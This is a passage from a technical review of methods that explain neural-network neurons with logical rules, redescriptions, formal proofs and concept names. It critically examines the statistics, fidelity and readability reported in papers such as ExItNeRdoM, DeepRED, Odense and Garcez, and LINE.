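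We can find this out by comparing the neurons' overlap among the dogs alone with the overlap we would expect by chance. If each neuron is active on 95% of the dogs and the two are otherwise unrelated, they should both be active on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the dogs, which matches the observed overlap. We can't use the Jaccard index for this, since it is even higher among the dogs, at 90.25/99.75, or about 0.90.

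The most informative images are the dogs on which a neuron is inactive, about five for each neuron. If the neurons respond to the same details, they should tend to miss the same dogs, but here they share only 0.25 misses on average. If each missed five dogs and at least three were the same, this would be good evidence of a closer link, because it would happen by chance only about six times in 10,000.

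The same problem affects the match between neurons for the digit 1 in three networks, which has an index of 0.95 on the training images. Suppose each of the three rules were true of 98.3% of the 1s and almost no other digits, and each missed 1s at random, independently of the others. The index would still be about 0.983³, or 0.95. Such rules would not be surprising in networks this accurate, so the whole match could be due to the three neurons responding to the same digit.

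To test this, we could list which of the roughly 6,700 images of the digit 1 in the training data each rule misses. If each rule misses 1.7% of them, or about 114 images, two unrelated rules would miss about two of the same images. If they missed 50 of the same images, the neurons would have more in common than the class. We would still have to look at the shared images, because both networks may simply fail on badly written digits.

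We could also test all the redescriptions together by shuffling the rows of one network's table within each class, so that one network's activations on an image of a 1 are paired with the other network's activations on a different image of a 1. This keeps any relation that comes from the shared class and destroys any closer one. If a new search finds about as many good redescriptions as before, the classes are enough to explain them. The comparison with untrained networks can't test this, because untrained networks don't separate the classes.

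This matters particularly for Mihelčić and colleagues' example redescriptions, which they selected partly because few classes dominated the supports. For the digit networks, 11,365 redescriptions passed the strictest version of this filter. The filter is a sensible way to find neurons that help recognise a class, but it also favours matches that the class can explain.

A link through the class can be useful, since we may want to know that both neurons respond to dogs. But it doesn't justify explaining one neuron by the other or claiming that they compute the same thing.

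### Is a p-value limit of 0.01 strict enough?

In their comparison of BERT with a smaller BERT model, Mihelčić and colleagues kept 317,284 redescriptions, all with p-values of at most 0.01. Among 317,284 unrelated pairs of rules, about 3,200 would pass this limit by chance, and the program must have tested more pairs than that because it discarded the ones that failed. If it tested 100 million unrelated pairs, about a million would pass.

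The usual correction divides the p-value limit by the number of attempts, which would give 10⁻¹⁰ here. How much this would help depends on how broad the rules are. Suppose two rules are each true of 760 of the 7,600 articles in that comparison. By chance, they would overlap on about 76 articles. To reach an index of 0.3, the minimum that Mihelčić and colleagues accept, they must overlap on 351, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the rules are unrelated. For narrow rules, the minimum index is therefore already much stricter than any reasonable p-value limit.

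For broad rules, only the p-value can lead us to reject a match. If two rules are each true of 80% of 10,000 entities, they overlap on 64% by chance and pass the limit of 0.01 with an overlap of 65.2%. With the corrected limit of 10⁻¹⁰, they would need an overlap of about 67.1%, which gives an index of 0.72 instead of the 0.67 expected by chance. An overlap this large is not due to luck, but knowing whether one rule is true of an entity still barely helps us predict whether the other is.

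So a limit of 0.01 is too lenient, but lowering it wouldn't remove weak matches. It would be better to report how far the index exceeds its chance value, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(J − chance value) / (1 − chance value)

For the broad rules this is (0.72 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.16. For narrow rules with an index of 0.72, it would be almost 0.72.

The p-value formula also assumes that entities are independent. This is doubtful for the satellite images that Méger and colleagues studied, where each pixel was an entity. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same field, so 60,000 pixels may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones, and the p-values will be far too low.

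### Fidelity of the assembled rules

Mihelčić and colleagues also tested whether their rules could reproduce a network's predictions, using one network for dementia and one for breast cancer. For each class, they chose redescriptions that were precise and together covered as many patients as possible. The table shows average fidelity over five splits of the data.

| Method | Dementia | Breast cancer |
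|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 0.559 | 0.896 |
| ExItNeRdoM, redescriptions | 0.431 | 0.967 |
| The same, without rules for the first hidden layer | 0.481 | – |
| The same, with the predicted class as an extra view | – | 0.977 |
| ExItNeRdoM, separate rules | 0.464 | 0.877 |
| REM-D | 0.451 | 0.898 |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | 0.448 | 0.898 |
| Pedagogical baseline | 0.440 | 0.896 |

On the dementia data, ECLAIRE scored highest, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. All the scores were low; even ECLAIRE's rules disagreed with the network on 44% of patients. Mihelčić and colleagues print only one set of redescriptions, and it has no description for "small memory concern", a rare diagnosis in these data.

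On breast cancer, ExItNeRdoM's redescriptions scored much higher than the other methods. However, the comparison favours them, because their views included the network's output neurons, whereas ECLAIRE's final rules use only the patients' data. In the printed example for dementia, the description of Alzheimer's disease requires that the output neuron for Alzheimer's not be between 0 and 0.09, which is close to using the network's answer. The breast cancer network has only one output neuron, so a single condition on it could reproduce every prediction.

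The breast cancer dataset has 569 cases, so five-fold testing should leave about 455 for finding rules, but Mihelčić and colleagues report about 560. This may be a slip, but if the search included the test cases, the reported fidelity would be too high.

Even if we accept the scores, we can't use them to judge whether the rules for hidden neurons are right. On the dementia data, Mihelčić and colleagues raised fidelity from 0.431 to 0.481 by deleting the rules for the first hidden layer, which were very complex. The redescriptions with the higher score therefore explain less of the network.

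A completely wrong rule can go unnoticed. Suppose a network predicts class 1 whenever hidden neuron h₁ or hidden neuron h₂ is active, and both are active on the same 30 of 100 inputs. We extract a perfect rule for h₁ and a rule for h₂ that is never true. Together, the rules still predict class 1 for exactly those 30 inputs, so fidelity is 100%, although the rule for h₂ misses every input on which h₂ is active. To catch this error, we have to compare each neuron's rule with that neuron's activations.

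### How errors add up in a chain

DeepRED learns its rules from recorded activations, but when we chain the rules to predict a neuron from the inputs, each rule relies on other rules' predictions, including their mistakes. Thrun warned in the 1990s, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, that such errors could accumulate when approximate methods are used on deep networks.

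Suppose every rule combines two conditions and is wrong on 2% of inputs even when both conditions are correct. Suppose also that each condition has its own rule in the layer below, and that all the errors are independent.

| Layers | Rules involved | At least one rule is wrong | Final answer is wrong if all rules are XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 7 | 13% | 12% |
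| 4 | 15 | 26% | 23% |
| 5 | 31 | 47% | 36% |

XOR is a particularly bad case because one wrong condition always changes the result, though a second mistake can cancel the first. Errors matter less with "and", because if p is false, "p and q" is false whatever we predict for q. If each condition is true half of the time, about half of the errors in the other one have no effect, so each layer adds only about two percentage points to the error rate.

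Real errors will rarely be independent. Difficult inputs may cause several rules to fail together, which would concentrate the errors on fewer inputs. We can measure the error that a rule inherits by scoring the rule twice, once with the recorded activations of the layer below and once with the predicted conditions, and taking the difference.

Chains of redescriptions are safer, at least over short distances. If a rule for one layer matches a rule for the next with a Jaccard index (J) of 0.8, and that second rule matches a rule for a third layer equally well, then the first and third rules must match with an index of at least 0.6. This is because 1 − J behaves like a distance, so the direct distance between two rules can't exceed the distance through a third. The guarantee weakens with each link and is gone after two links of 0.5 or five of 0.8.

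### Which activations have an effect?

We saw that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50 by setting one filter at a time to zero. For each image, they combined the change in accuracy with the change in loss, which also reflects the probability the network gives the correct class. They then ranked the images by the filter's average activation and calculated how much of its total effect came from the top-ranked images.

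| Images with the highest activation | Average share of the filter's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about eight times as much effect as the average image, so high activations do matter more, but there are very few of them. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

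A neuron may also respond to something different at lower activations. One filter in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations, but to dog-like animals at lower ones. A rule for the highest range could be perfectly accurate and still suggest that the filter is a snow detector.

These results favour low thresholds. For a ReLU neuron, a threshold of zero excludes none of the effect that Oikarinen and Weng measured, since setting an activation to zero changes nothing if it is already zero. But one rule then has to cover both the snow and the dogs. Dividing the range into intervals, as ExItNeRdoM does, allows a separate rule for each, but we then need to know which intervals matter. We could add up the neuron's effect on the inputs that a rule covers and divide it by the neuron's total effect. This would show, for example, that a rule covering 2% of images accounts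 for only 10% of the effect.

The measurements also have limitations. Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or harm the network, so tiny changes at low activation can together make up a large share of the total. Setting a neuron to zero can't show what its inactivity contributes. To test a rule about when a neuron is off, we would have to switch it on and see what changes.

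### Testing a rule by intervention

If the rule "z is active when a and b are" is faithful, switching off either a or b should make z inactive. If only a is on, switching on b should activate z. Changing neurons that the rule doesn't mention should rarely affect whether z is active. If it does, the rule lacks a condition such as "not c".

We can also replace the neuron with its rule. Suppose neuron z's activation averages 2.1 when the rule is true and 0.1 when it is false. For each input, we set z's activation to the matching average, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much the output changes. Oikarinen and Weng use this kind of test for explanations made of concepts. The test gives the most weight to errors that most affect later layers, so it can show whether a threshold has discarded important information.

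The output may hardly change even if the rule is bad, because other neurons can carry the same information. We should therefore compare the result with what happens when we fix z at its overall average activation. If the rule does no better than this constant, the test provides no evidence for it.

Interventions can test whether counterparts in two networks have the same effect, though not whether one influences the other, because the networks aren't connected. For the digit 1, we could silence neuron 140 in the first network and the matching group in the second, then check whether both networks start to misread the same images. Both will probably have trouble with ones, so we should again compare only images of that digit.

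### Proving a rule

A rule that holds for every input we test might still fail for others. For small networks, we can prove that no input breaks the rule. Thrun does this by giving every neuron an interval of possible activations and narrowing the intervals until they contradict each other.

For example, suppose neurons p and q have activations between 0 and 1, and a neuron r in the next layer is active if

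3p + q − 2 > 0

We can prove that r is active whenever p is at least 0.7. For these values of p, the smallest possible sum is 3 × 0.7 + 0 − 2 = 0.1, which is above zero, so r must be active.

If we lower the threshold for p to 0.6, the smallest possible sum is −0.2, and the contradiction disappears. Working backwards, we find that the sum can be zero or less only if q is at most 2 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2. Suppose p and q both depend on a single input x, with p = x and q = 0.5 + 0.5x. If p is at least 0.6, then so is x, and q must be at least 0.8. This contradicts the limit of 0.2, so the rule also holds for 0.6.

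Thrun repeats such steps forwards and backwards through all the layers. Real neurons have many inputs, so he uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints. Any rule proven in this way is correct, but the method can fail to prove a correct rule because it passes only separate intervals from one layer to the next. Suppose three neurons have activations between 0 and 1 that always add up to 1.5, and a fourth is active if their sum exceeds 1. The fourth is always active, but the method can't prove this. Each of the three can have any activation between 0 and 1, so their intervals allow all three to be zero.

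Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm. The rules specify which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table. To find each rule, he started with a single position and widened the intervals of joint angles around it as long as he could prove that they were safe. One rule set only upper limits on two joints and covered 17.1% of all positions. On average, 11 rules were enough to cover half of the positions, but even 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because positions near the boundary between safe and unsafe need very specific rules.

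These rules link inputs to outputs, but the same calculation works for a neuron and the layer before it, and it would be fast even in a large network because it involves only one layer. However, we usually couldn't prove that a short rule holds. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + 2b − 3 and also receives 998 weak connections, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. If a and b are 1, they bring the sum to 1. The weak connections could subtract as much as 4.99, if the inputs with negative weights were all 1 and those with positive weights all 0, so we can't prove that "a and b" is enough. Yet if the weak inputs vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, they will typically change the sum by only about 0.09, and the rule will practically never fail.

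### Proven patterns of neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for patterns of active and inactive ReLU neurons that guarantee a particular output. Their example is a network with two inputs and two neurons in each of two hidden layers. If the neurons in the first layer have activations a and b, those in the second compute

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b)
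d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)

If a is active and b isn't, then c must be active and d inactive, so the network predicts class 1. This rule describes c and d in terms of the layer before them, and it provably holds for every possible input.

The condition on b is necessary because c is inactive when a = 1 and b = 4, which the network produces for the inputs 2.5 and 1.5. But if b never exceeded 2.5 times a in our data, the simpler rule "c is active when a is" would have no exceptions in that data, and nothing in it would lead a method that learns from recorded activations to include b.

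Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. One is to shorten a pattern step by step, using Reluplex, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks, to check that it still guarantees the output. The other is to train a decision tree on recorded activations and then check its rules with Reluplex. They aim for a minimal pattern, one that would lose the guarantee if any neuron were dropped. If a proof would take too long, they suggest testing the pattern on new data or accepting a guarantee that it holds with a certain probability.

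Even if we prove that a pattern always activates a neuron, the neuron may also be active on many inputs without the pattern. As a predictor of the neuron's activity, the pattern would have perfect precision but possibly very low recall. For a complete description, we would also have to prove that the neuron is active only when at least one of our patterns holds.

Even a proof in both directions doesn't show that the neuron z uses the neurons in the rule. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, but only one connects to z. Their activations are the same on every input, so any proven rule for z remains true if we swap one for the other. To tell them apart, we have to let the activations of their layer vary freely, as in the first step of the example with p and q, or look at z's weights.

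### How large can the network be?

A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so 700 of them have 2⁷⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. A proof may have to deal with many of these, although most are usually irrelevant to a particular question.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by starting from one input and recording which hidden neurons it activates. They then look for a condition that this input meets and that guarantees the same class for every other input meeting it. A general-purpose solver searches for a proof of this guarantee. It can try the recorded states first and still consider others, or it can treat some neurons as fixed in their recorded states. If it fixes neurons, the explanation also includes the conditions under which they keep those states.

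Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)
h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ is at least four times h₂. The input (1, 1, 3) gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, so it belongs to class 1. If we fix both neurons in these states, the explanation must include 2x₁ + x₃ > 0, which keeps h₁ active, and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which keeps h₂ inactive. These two conditions are enough to guarantee class 1.

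Kolárik and colleagues also tried fixing only some neurons. They changed the input slightly so that the network predicted another class, and did not fix the neurons that switched on or off as a result. These neurons are the most likely to matter for the boundary between the two classes.

The tests used fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer and up to 14 hidden layers for images or eight for medical data. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. The solver never finished for networks with more than four layers unless it had information about the neurons' states, which let it explain much deeper ones. On small networks for heart-attack risk, the explanations found by fixing every neuron covered everything that those found by only guiding the solver did, although fixing every neuron might be expected to give very narrow explanations.

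With 200 neurons per layer, many more attempts ran out of time. The explanations can also take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each, so a person can't read them without further processing. They guarantee the predicted class but not the activation of a particular hidden neuron.

A second method from Kolárik and colleagues comes closer to explaining neurons by other neurons. It treats each layer as one step of a process and looks for limits on the neurons' activations that hold at the start, carry over from each layer to the next, and guarantee the class at the end. On the medical networks, which have 13 or 15 inputs, fixing the neurons' states made the search much faster, and without this it mostly ran out of time. The prototype never finished on the image tasks, which have at least 784 inputs.

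## Can the rules be short enough to read and still be accurate?

Some of the proven explanations from Kolárik and colleagues fill hundreds of megabytes, which is too long for anyone to read. We can usually shorten a rule if we accept more mistakes. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, argues that logical rules can match most networks as closely as we like, and that the difficulty is how complex the rules then become. So we need to know how many mistakes we have to accept to get a readable rule.

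### Trading complexity for error

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez measured this for individual neurons. They used M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold, and searched for them as follows:

1. Choose the threshold for the neuron that is most informative about the network's final answer.
2. For each neuron that feeds into it, choose the threshold that is most informative about whether the first neuron is above its own. The condition is "above" if the weight is positive and "not above" if it is negative.
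3. Sort these conditions by the size of the weight, largest first.
4. Take the first condition, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and try every possible M for each group.
5. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

A neuron with 128 inputs has 8,256 rules to compare, although its inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible subsets. In a convolutional layer, Odense and Garcez explained only the position in each filter's map whose threshold was most informative about the answer.

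The error is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. The complexity is

log(M × C(N, M)) / log(the largest such product for any rule over the neuron's inputs)

where M × C(N, M) is the number of conditions we would need if we wrote the rule with only "and" and "or". For example, "at least 2 of a, b and c" becomes "a and b, or a and c, or b and c", which has six. The complexity is 0 for a single condition and 1 for the most complex rule possible. The number β sets how much accuracy we will give up for a simpler rule.

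One example comes from a network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. A neuron in the first layer receives a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the search found three rules for it at different values of β. The complexities follow from the formula. The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results suggest that these are fractions rather than percentages, so the table gives them as fractions.

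| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error | Total at β = 0.01 | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each value of β selects a different rule. Shortening the rule from 13 pixels to four raises the error by less than two percentage points, which is worthwhile, but the last step to a single pixel triples the error.

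This neuron is not important, though. Its threshold has an information gain of 0.015 bits, and a yes-or-no condition could provide up to 1 bit, so even this filter's most informative position is almost no help in predicting the class by itself.

### Why the last layer is easier

Odense and Garcez then studied three networks for handwritten digits, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer with one neuron per digit. One used ReLU neurons, and another used tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. In the third, they trained the first three layers as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then added the output layer. They always used the recorded activations of the layer below, so errors could not build up from one layer to the next.

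In the ReLU and tanh networks, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. The same was true of two more networks, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for the Olivetti photographs of 40 people's faces. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that is never true, assuming that the classes are equally common and each output neuron is above its threshold only for its own class.

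| Data | No penalty: complexity, accuracy | β = 0.1: complexity, accuracy | Rule that is never true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03, 100% | 0.024, 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Digits | 0.7, 99.6% | 0.06, 98.7% | 90% |
| Clothes | 0.28, 99.3% | 0.06, 98.8% | 90% |

For the digits, a 45-of-90 rule would have a complexity of about 0.7, and a 3-of-9 rule about 0.06. So a small penalty on complexity replaces a rule too long to hold in mind with one that fits on a line, and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. Accuracies near 99% are less impressive than they look, because a useless rule reaches 90%, but the short rules still remove most of that rule's errors. However, there are ten short rules, and if each is wrong on a different 1.3% of the images, together they make errors on 13%.

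The inner layers were harder. For the second layer of the tanh network, rules with a complexity of 0.18 were wrong on 6.6% of images, and rules with a complexity of 0.048 were wrong on 8.4%. The corresponding errors for the autoencoder were 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144 and 9.6% at 0.053. Here too, we can't judge the errors without knowing how often the neurons are above their thresholds. An error of 8% is quite good for a neuron above its threshold on half of the images, but not for one above it on only a tenth.

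The third layer was the hardest to describe in both the ReLU and tanh networks, and no rule of any complexity was satisfactory there. Odense and Garcez suspect that its neurons have many inputs that are too weak to include individually but matter together. The first three layers were easier to describe with tanh than with ReLU. The lowest possible error was about the same, but the tanh rules could be made much simpler before the error rose, perhaps because fewer inputs are marginally relevant when activations level off.

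The autoencoder doesn't fit the pattern. Its third layer was easier to describe than those of the other networks, but no rule, simple or complex, accurately described its output layer. The paper's abstract nevertheless includes autoencoders among the networks with a "highly explainable" output layer.

The complexity formula also measures reading effort badly. For a neuron with 128 inputs, a rule that requires all 128 conditions has a complexity of 0.054 and the 3-of-9 rule has 0.061, although most people would rather read the 3-of-9 rule.

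### Does this rule out short rules in general?

Odense and Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because their search allows only one threshold per input and one M-of-N rule per neuron. The search also ranks inputs by weight alone, so an input with a large weight comes first even if its activation hardly varies. They concede that the search can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in an image.

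Tests on small networks suggest how much a better search might matter. They compared the search for M-of-N rules with CORELS, a program that finds the best list of rules within set limits. For the first layer of a network that evaluates cars, the CORELS rules were wrong on 6.6% of examples and the M-of-N rules on 9.7%, at nearly the same complexity. The paper calls such differences marginal, but if a better search also removed a third of the errors in the inner layers of the digit networks, those layers would look considerably more explainable. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA network with 25 hidden neurons, so the comparison couldn't be extended to larger networks.

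Inner layers of ordinary networks probably don't have rules that are both simple and accurate. The digit experiments alone don't establish this, but independent evidence supports it. Arora and colleagues, who didn't use M-of-N rules, needed about 100 incoming links per neuron to preserve most of a language model's preference in a simple grammar task. Odense tried a wider range of networks in his thesis and reports that generally only the final layer has simple and accurate rules.

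Even in the last layer, high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that rules work the way the network does. Odense and Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images, with small changes chosen to mislead the digit network, and it misclassified all of them. When they replaced the output layer with their most complex rules, 376 were classified correctly. They mention this as a possible defence against such attacks, but the rules fail as an explanation because their output differed from the network's on at least those 376 images.

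### A rule with 24 conditions

Rules that combine "and", "or" and "not" freely can fit a neuron more closely than a single M-of-N rule, but they can also become very long. Mihelčić and colleagues print a set of redescriptions for their dementia network, and the one for Alzheimer's disease has the following parts:

| View | Conditions | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 3 | 1 |
| Output layer | 1 | 1 |
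| Second hidden layer | 9 | 2 |
| First hidden layer | 24 | 4 |

The rule for the first hidden layer involves 17 neurons. Only neuron 44 appears in all four alternatives. Its activation must be above roughly 0.6 in two of them and between about −0.3 and 0.54 in the other two. Either moderate or high activation of neuron 44 can therefore satisfy the rule for Alzheimer's disease, depending on the other 16 neurons.

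The extra length doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Fidelity rose from 0.431 to 0.481 when Mihelčić and colleagues dropped the long rules for the first hidden layer. They call the improvement significant, but fidelity typically varied by about 0.09 between the five splits of the data, so the rise may be noise.

Many of the conditions also exclude very little. The printed activations in this layer run from −0.99 to 0.99, and 13 of the 24 intervals cover more than half of that range. For example, neuron 51's activation must be between −0.81 and 0.94.

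Some of the other rules are short for the same reason. For cognitively normal patients, the output-layer rule requires only that the neuron for "normal" be between 0 and 0.99, which is true of almost any patient. For late impairment, the rule for the first hidden layer has two conditions, but one allows neuron 17 to be anywhere from −0.99 to 0.84. A reader would understand these rules easily but learn almost nothing from them, so length is a poor measure unless we also know how much each condition excludes.

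We can remove useless conditions automatically. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, added such a step to DeepRED. Their program goes through the rules for a neuron one at a time, starting with the least precise. For each rule, it tries deleting the whole rule, deleting each of its conditions, and merging it with each of the other rules. It then makes the change that improves accuracy the most, or leaves the rule alone if no change improves accuracy. The program repeats this after each tree and each substitution so that useless conditions don't multiply in later steps.

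CRED merged rules more simply, by keeping only the columns that two rules share and using the looser of the two thresholds for each. For example, "a is at most 0.3, b is above 4 and c is above 2" and "a is at most 0.2, b is above 3 and d is above 2" become "a is at most 0.3 and b is above 3". This produces short rules quickly, but without checking what effect the deleted conditions had. González and colleagues found it too aggressive for deep networks.

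### Finding a few rules among 314,473

Short rules don't help if there are too many to read. When Mihelčić and colleagues related 100 neurons of a digit network to the pixels of 10,000 images, they got 314,473 redescriptions. At one per minute for eight hours a day, reading them would take 655 days. Raising the threshold for the Jaccard index wouldn't reduce the number enough, since more than 20,000 redescriptions have an index of at least 0.7 even without near-duplicates.

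ExItNeRdoM groups redescriptions by neuron, so a reader interested in one neuron can ignore the others. But a neuron can have up to 2,000 redescriptions, which is still far too many to read. At that limit, 100 neurons would account for only 200,000 of the total. The rest probably come from sets for individual pixels, which the program can also treat as targets. The dementia network is more manageable, with 295 redescriptions for 18 described neurons, or about 16 each.

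Mihelčić and colleagues also filtered by class purity, which they measured by entropy:

entropy = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the share of each class among the entities a redescription covers. The entropy is zero if they all belong to one class. In the dementia data, it is 0.33 bits for a group with 63 Alzheimer's patients and four with late impairment, and 0.78 bits for a group with 94 normal patients and 28 with memory concern. It rises to 1.60 bits for a group with 111, 62, 35 and seven patients from four classes. The strict filter keeps redescriptions whose entropy is below half of the highest value found, and the looser one allows up to 90% of it. Both also apply the stricter limits on index and support described earlier.

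| Data | Found | Pass the looser filter | Pass the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit networks | 100,043 | 24,490 | 11,365 |
| Four ResNets | 184,380 | 8,869 | 3,337 |
| BERT and words in news articles | 18,235 | 2 | 2 |
| Dementia network and patient data | 295 | 38 | 4 |

The filters leave too many rules for the image networks and almost none for the news articles. They also don't ensure variety. Both surviving redescriptions for BERT contain neuron 666 and the words "aspx" and "target", and they cover 856 and 862 business articles, probably mostly the same ones.

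Filtering by purity also favours neurons that respond to whole classes over those that respond to parts or properties many classes share. With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is 3.32 bits. If the highest value found is close to this, the strict filter keeps a neuron that responds equally to three kinds of animal (1.58 bits) but rejects one that responds equally to four (2 bits). A neuron for fur might therefore be dropped from the list, even though it is the kind of intermediate step we'd like to find in a hidden layer.

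Mihelčić and colleagues suggest other ways to narrow the search, such as selecting a small representative subset of redescriptions, or starting with an input that the network gets wrong and looking only at the redescriptions that cover it. The second option seems the most practical, because it starts from a specific question. For an overview of a layer, it would make more sense to choose the rules as a set, as ExplaiNN does with minimum description length, so that each rule has to add something the others don't.

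Very wide intervals remain a problem after filtering, no matter which program found the redescriptions. The sets for single neurons are less affected because they start from narrow bins, but neurons in image networks are often hard to describe individually.

### Finding names for the neurons

In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) extracted the rule "If LW is active and SG is not, the image shows a street" from VGG16, an image network, and then named the filters by hand. The rule is short, but it explains nothing until we know what the filters LW and SG respond to.

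They trained the network on photographs of three of five kinds of road scene at a time. A filter counts as active if its total activation over the image is above its average on the training images. Decision trees then predict the class from which of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer are active. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the method produced 25 rules with 127 conditions in total, using only 33 of the filters. The rules were 89.4% accurate on validation images, compared with 94.8% for the network.

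That was the best of the ten combinations of scenes. On average, the rules were about ten percentage points less accurate than the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 68.9%. When Townsend and colleagues added earlier layers, accuracy dropped further and the number of conditions grew exponentially, even though they stopped growing the trees sooner.

To name a filter, they looked at the ten training images with the highest total activation. One filter's images show crowds, another's show cars, and others show cliffs, tree trunks or tree tops. They named filter LW "crowd" and filter SG "grass", so the rule is "people and no grass means a street". This makes sense for a network trained only on images of deserts, forests and streets, though a person wouldn't reason this way. The rule also explains one of the network's mistakes, because both classified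 a forest road with people on it as a street. Other filters have names that are little more than placeholders, such as "grey" and "TreesMisc".

The names come from the ten strongest images, but the condition is true whenever the activation is above average, which could be a third or half of all images. So the "crowd" condition may hold for many streets without a crowd. Oikarinen and Weng's snow filter had the same problem, since it responded to dogs at lower activations. Townsend and colleagues could have checked for this by looking at images just above the threshold.

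Dalal, in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, tested names for neurons on new images. The names came from concept induction, which searches a class hierarchy for a description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. Dalal applied this method to the 64 neurons of a layer in a scene classifier, using a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. For each neuron, the positive examples were images for which its activation was above 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images for which it was below 20%. People had already labelled the objects in these images.

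Dalal then searched Google Images for each name and counted the name as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. "Crosswalk" worked well for neuron 1, which was activated by 89% of crosswalk pictures and only 29% of other pictures. "River water" failed for neuron 11, which was activated by 32% of river water pictures and 22% of others. "Building" was confirmed for neuron 0 because 89% of building pictures activated it, but so did 72% of other pictures. Someone who reads "building" in a rule would expect it to be false for a picture without buildings, but it would usually be true.

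A further test on pictures held back for the purpose compared how strongly the neuron was activated by the named concept and by others:

| Source of the names | Confirmed names | Significant difference in the further test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect, which matches images with common words | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4, given the object labels of the images | 27 | 25 |

"Building" was concept induction's only failure. But GPT-4 provided more names that passed both tests, so these counts don't support Dalal's conclusion that concept induction outperforms both alternatives. One advantage of concept induction is that we can trace how it arrived at a name. Even with GPT-4, more than half of the 64 neurons had no confirmed name.

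The newest of these methods, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need labelled objects. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores before proposing the next concept. After ten rounds, it also tries to summarise the three best concepts, and LINE selects the candidate with the highest score. For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final concept was "weightlifting".

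About a quarter of the winning names were new guesses by the language model rather than ImageNet classes. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the names by measuring how often a generated picture of the named concept activates the neuron more than a control image does. LINE averaged 95%, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. But this test favours LINE, which chooses names by their effect on generated pictures. When LINE used a different generator from the one in the test, its score dropped but was still higher than those of the other methods.

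Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a test without generated pictures. A separate model estimated how well each image in a dataset fits the neuron's name, and they correlated these estimates with the neuron's activation. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for the next best method and 0.024 for the other two. They take LINE's lead as evidence that its names fit the full range of activations. But a correlation of 0.047 means the name accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in activation. The correlation must be low partly because the model that judges the fit makes errors. Even so, the result suggests the names describe the strongest activations and little else.

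The most convincing evidence for LINE's neuron names comes from editing photographs. When a volcano or a steam train was removed from a picture, the activation of the neuron with that name fell to almost zero. The editing tool sometimes fails to remove the object or damages the rest of the picture, so it isn't always clear whether a failed test means the name is wrong. The LINE paper also says that the method may capture only one meaning of a neuron that has several, and that it needs an image generator that can depict the subject, which may not exist for medical scans.

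These methods all name neurons rather than the conditions a rule contains. "Crowd" might be a good name for a high activation, but we still wouldn't know what "neuron 23 is between 0.98 and 1.41" means. To name that condition, we'd need to compare the inputs inside the interval with those on either side of it. Redescriptions with clinical data come closest, because the clinical rule describes the interval itself.

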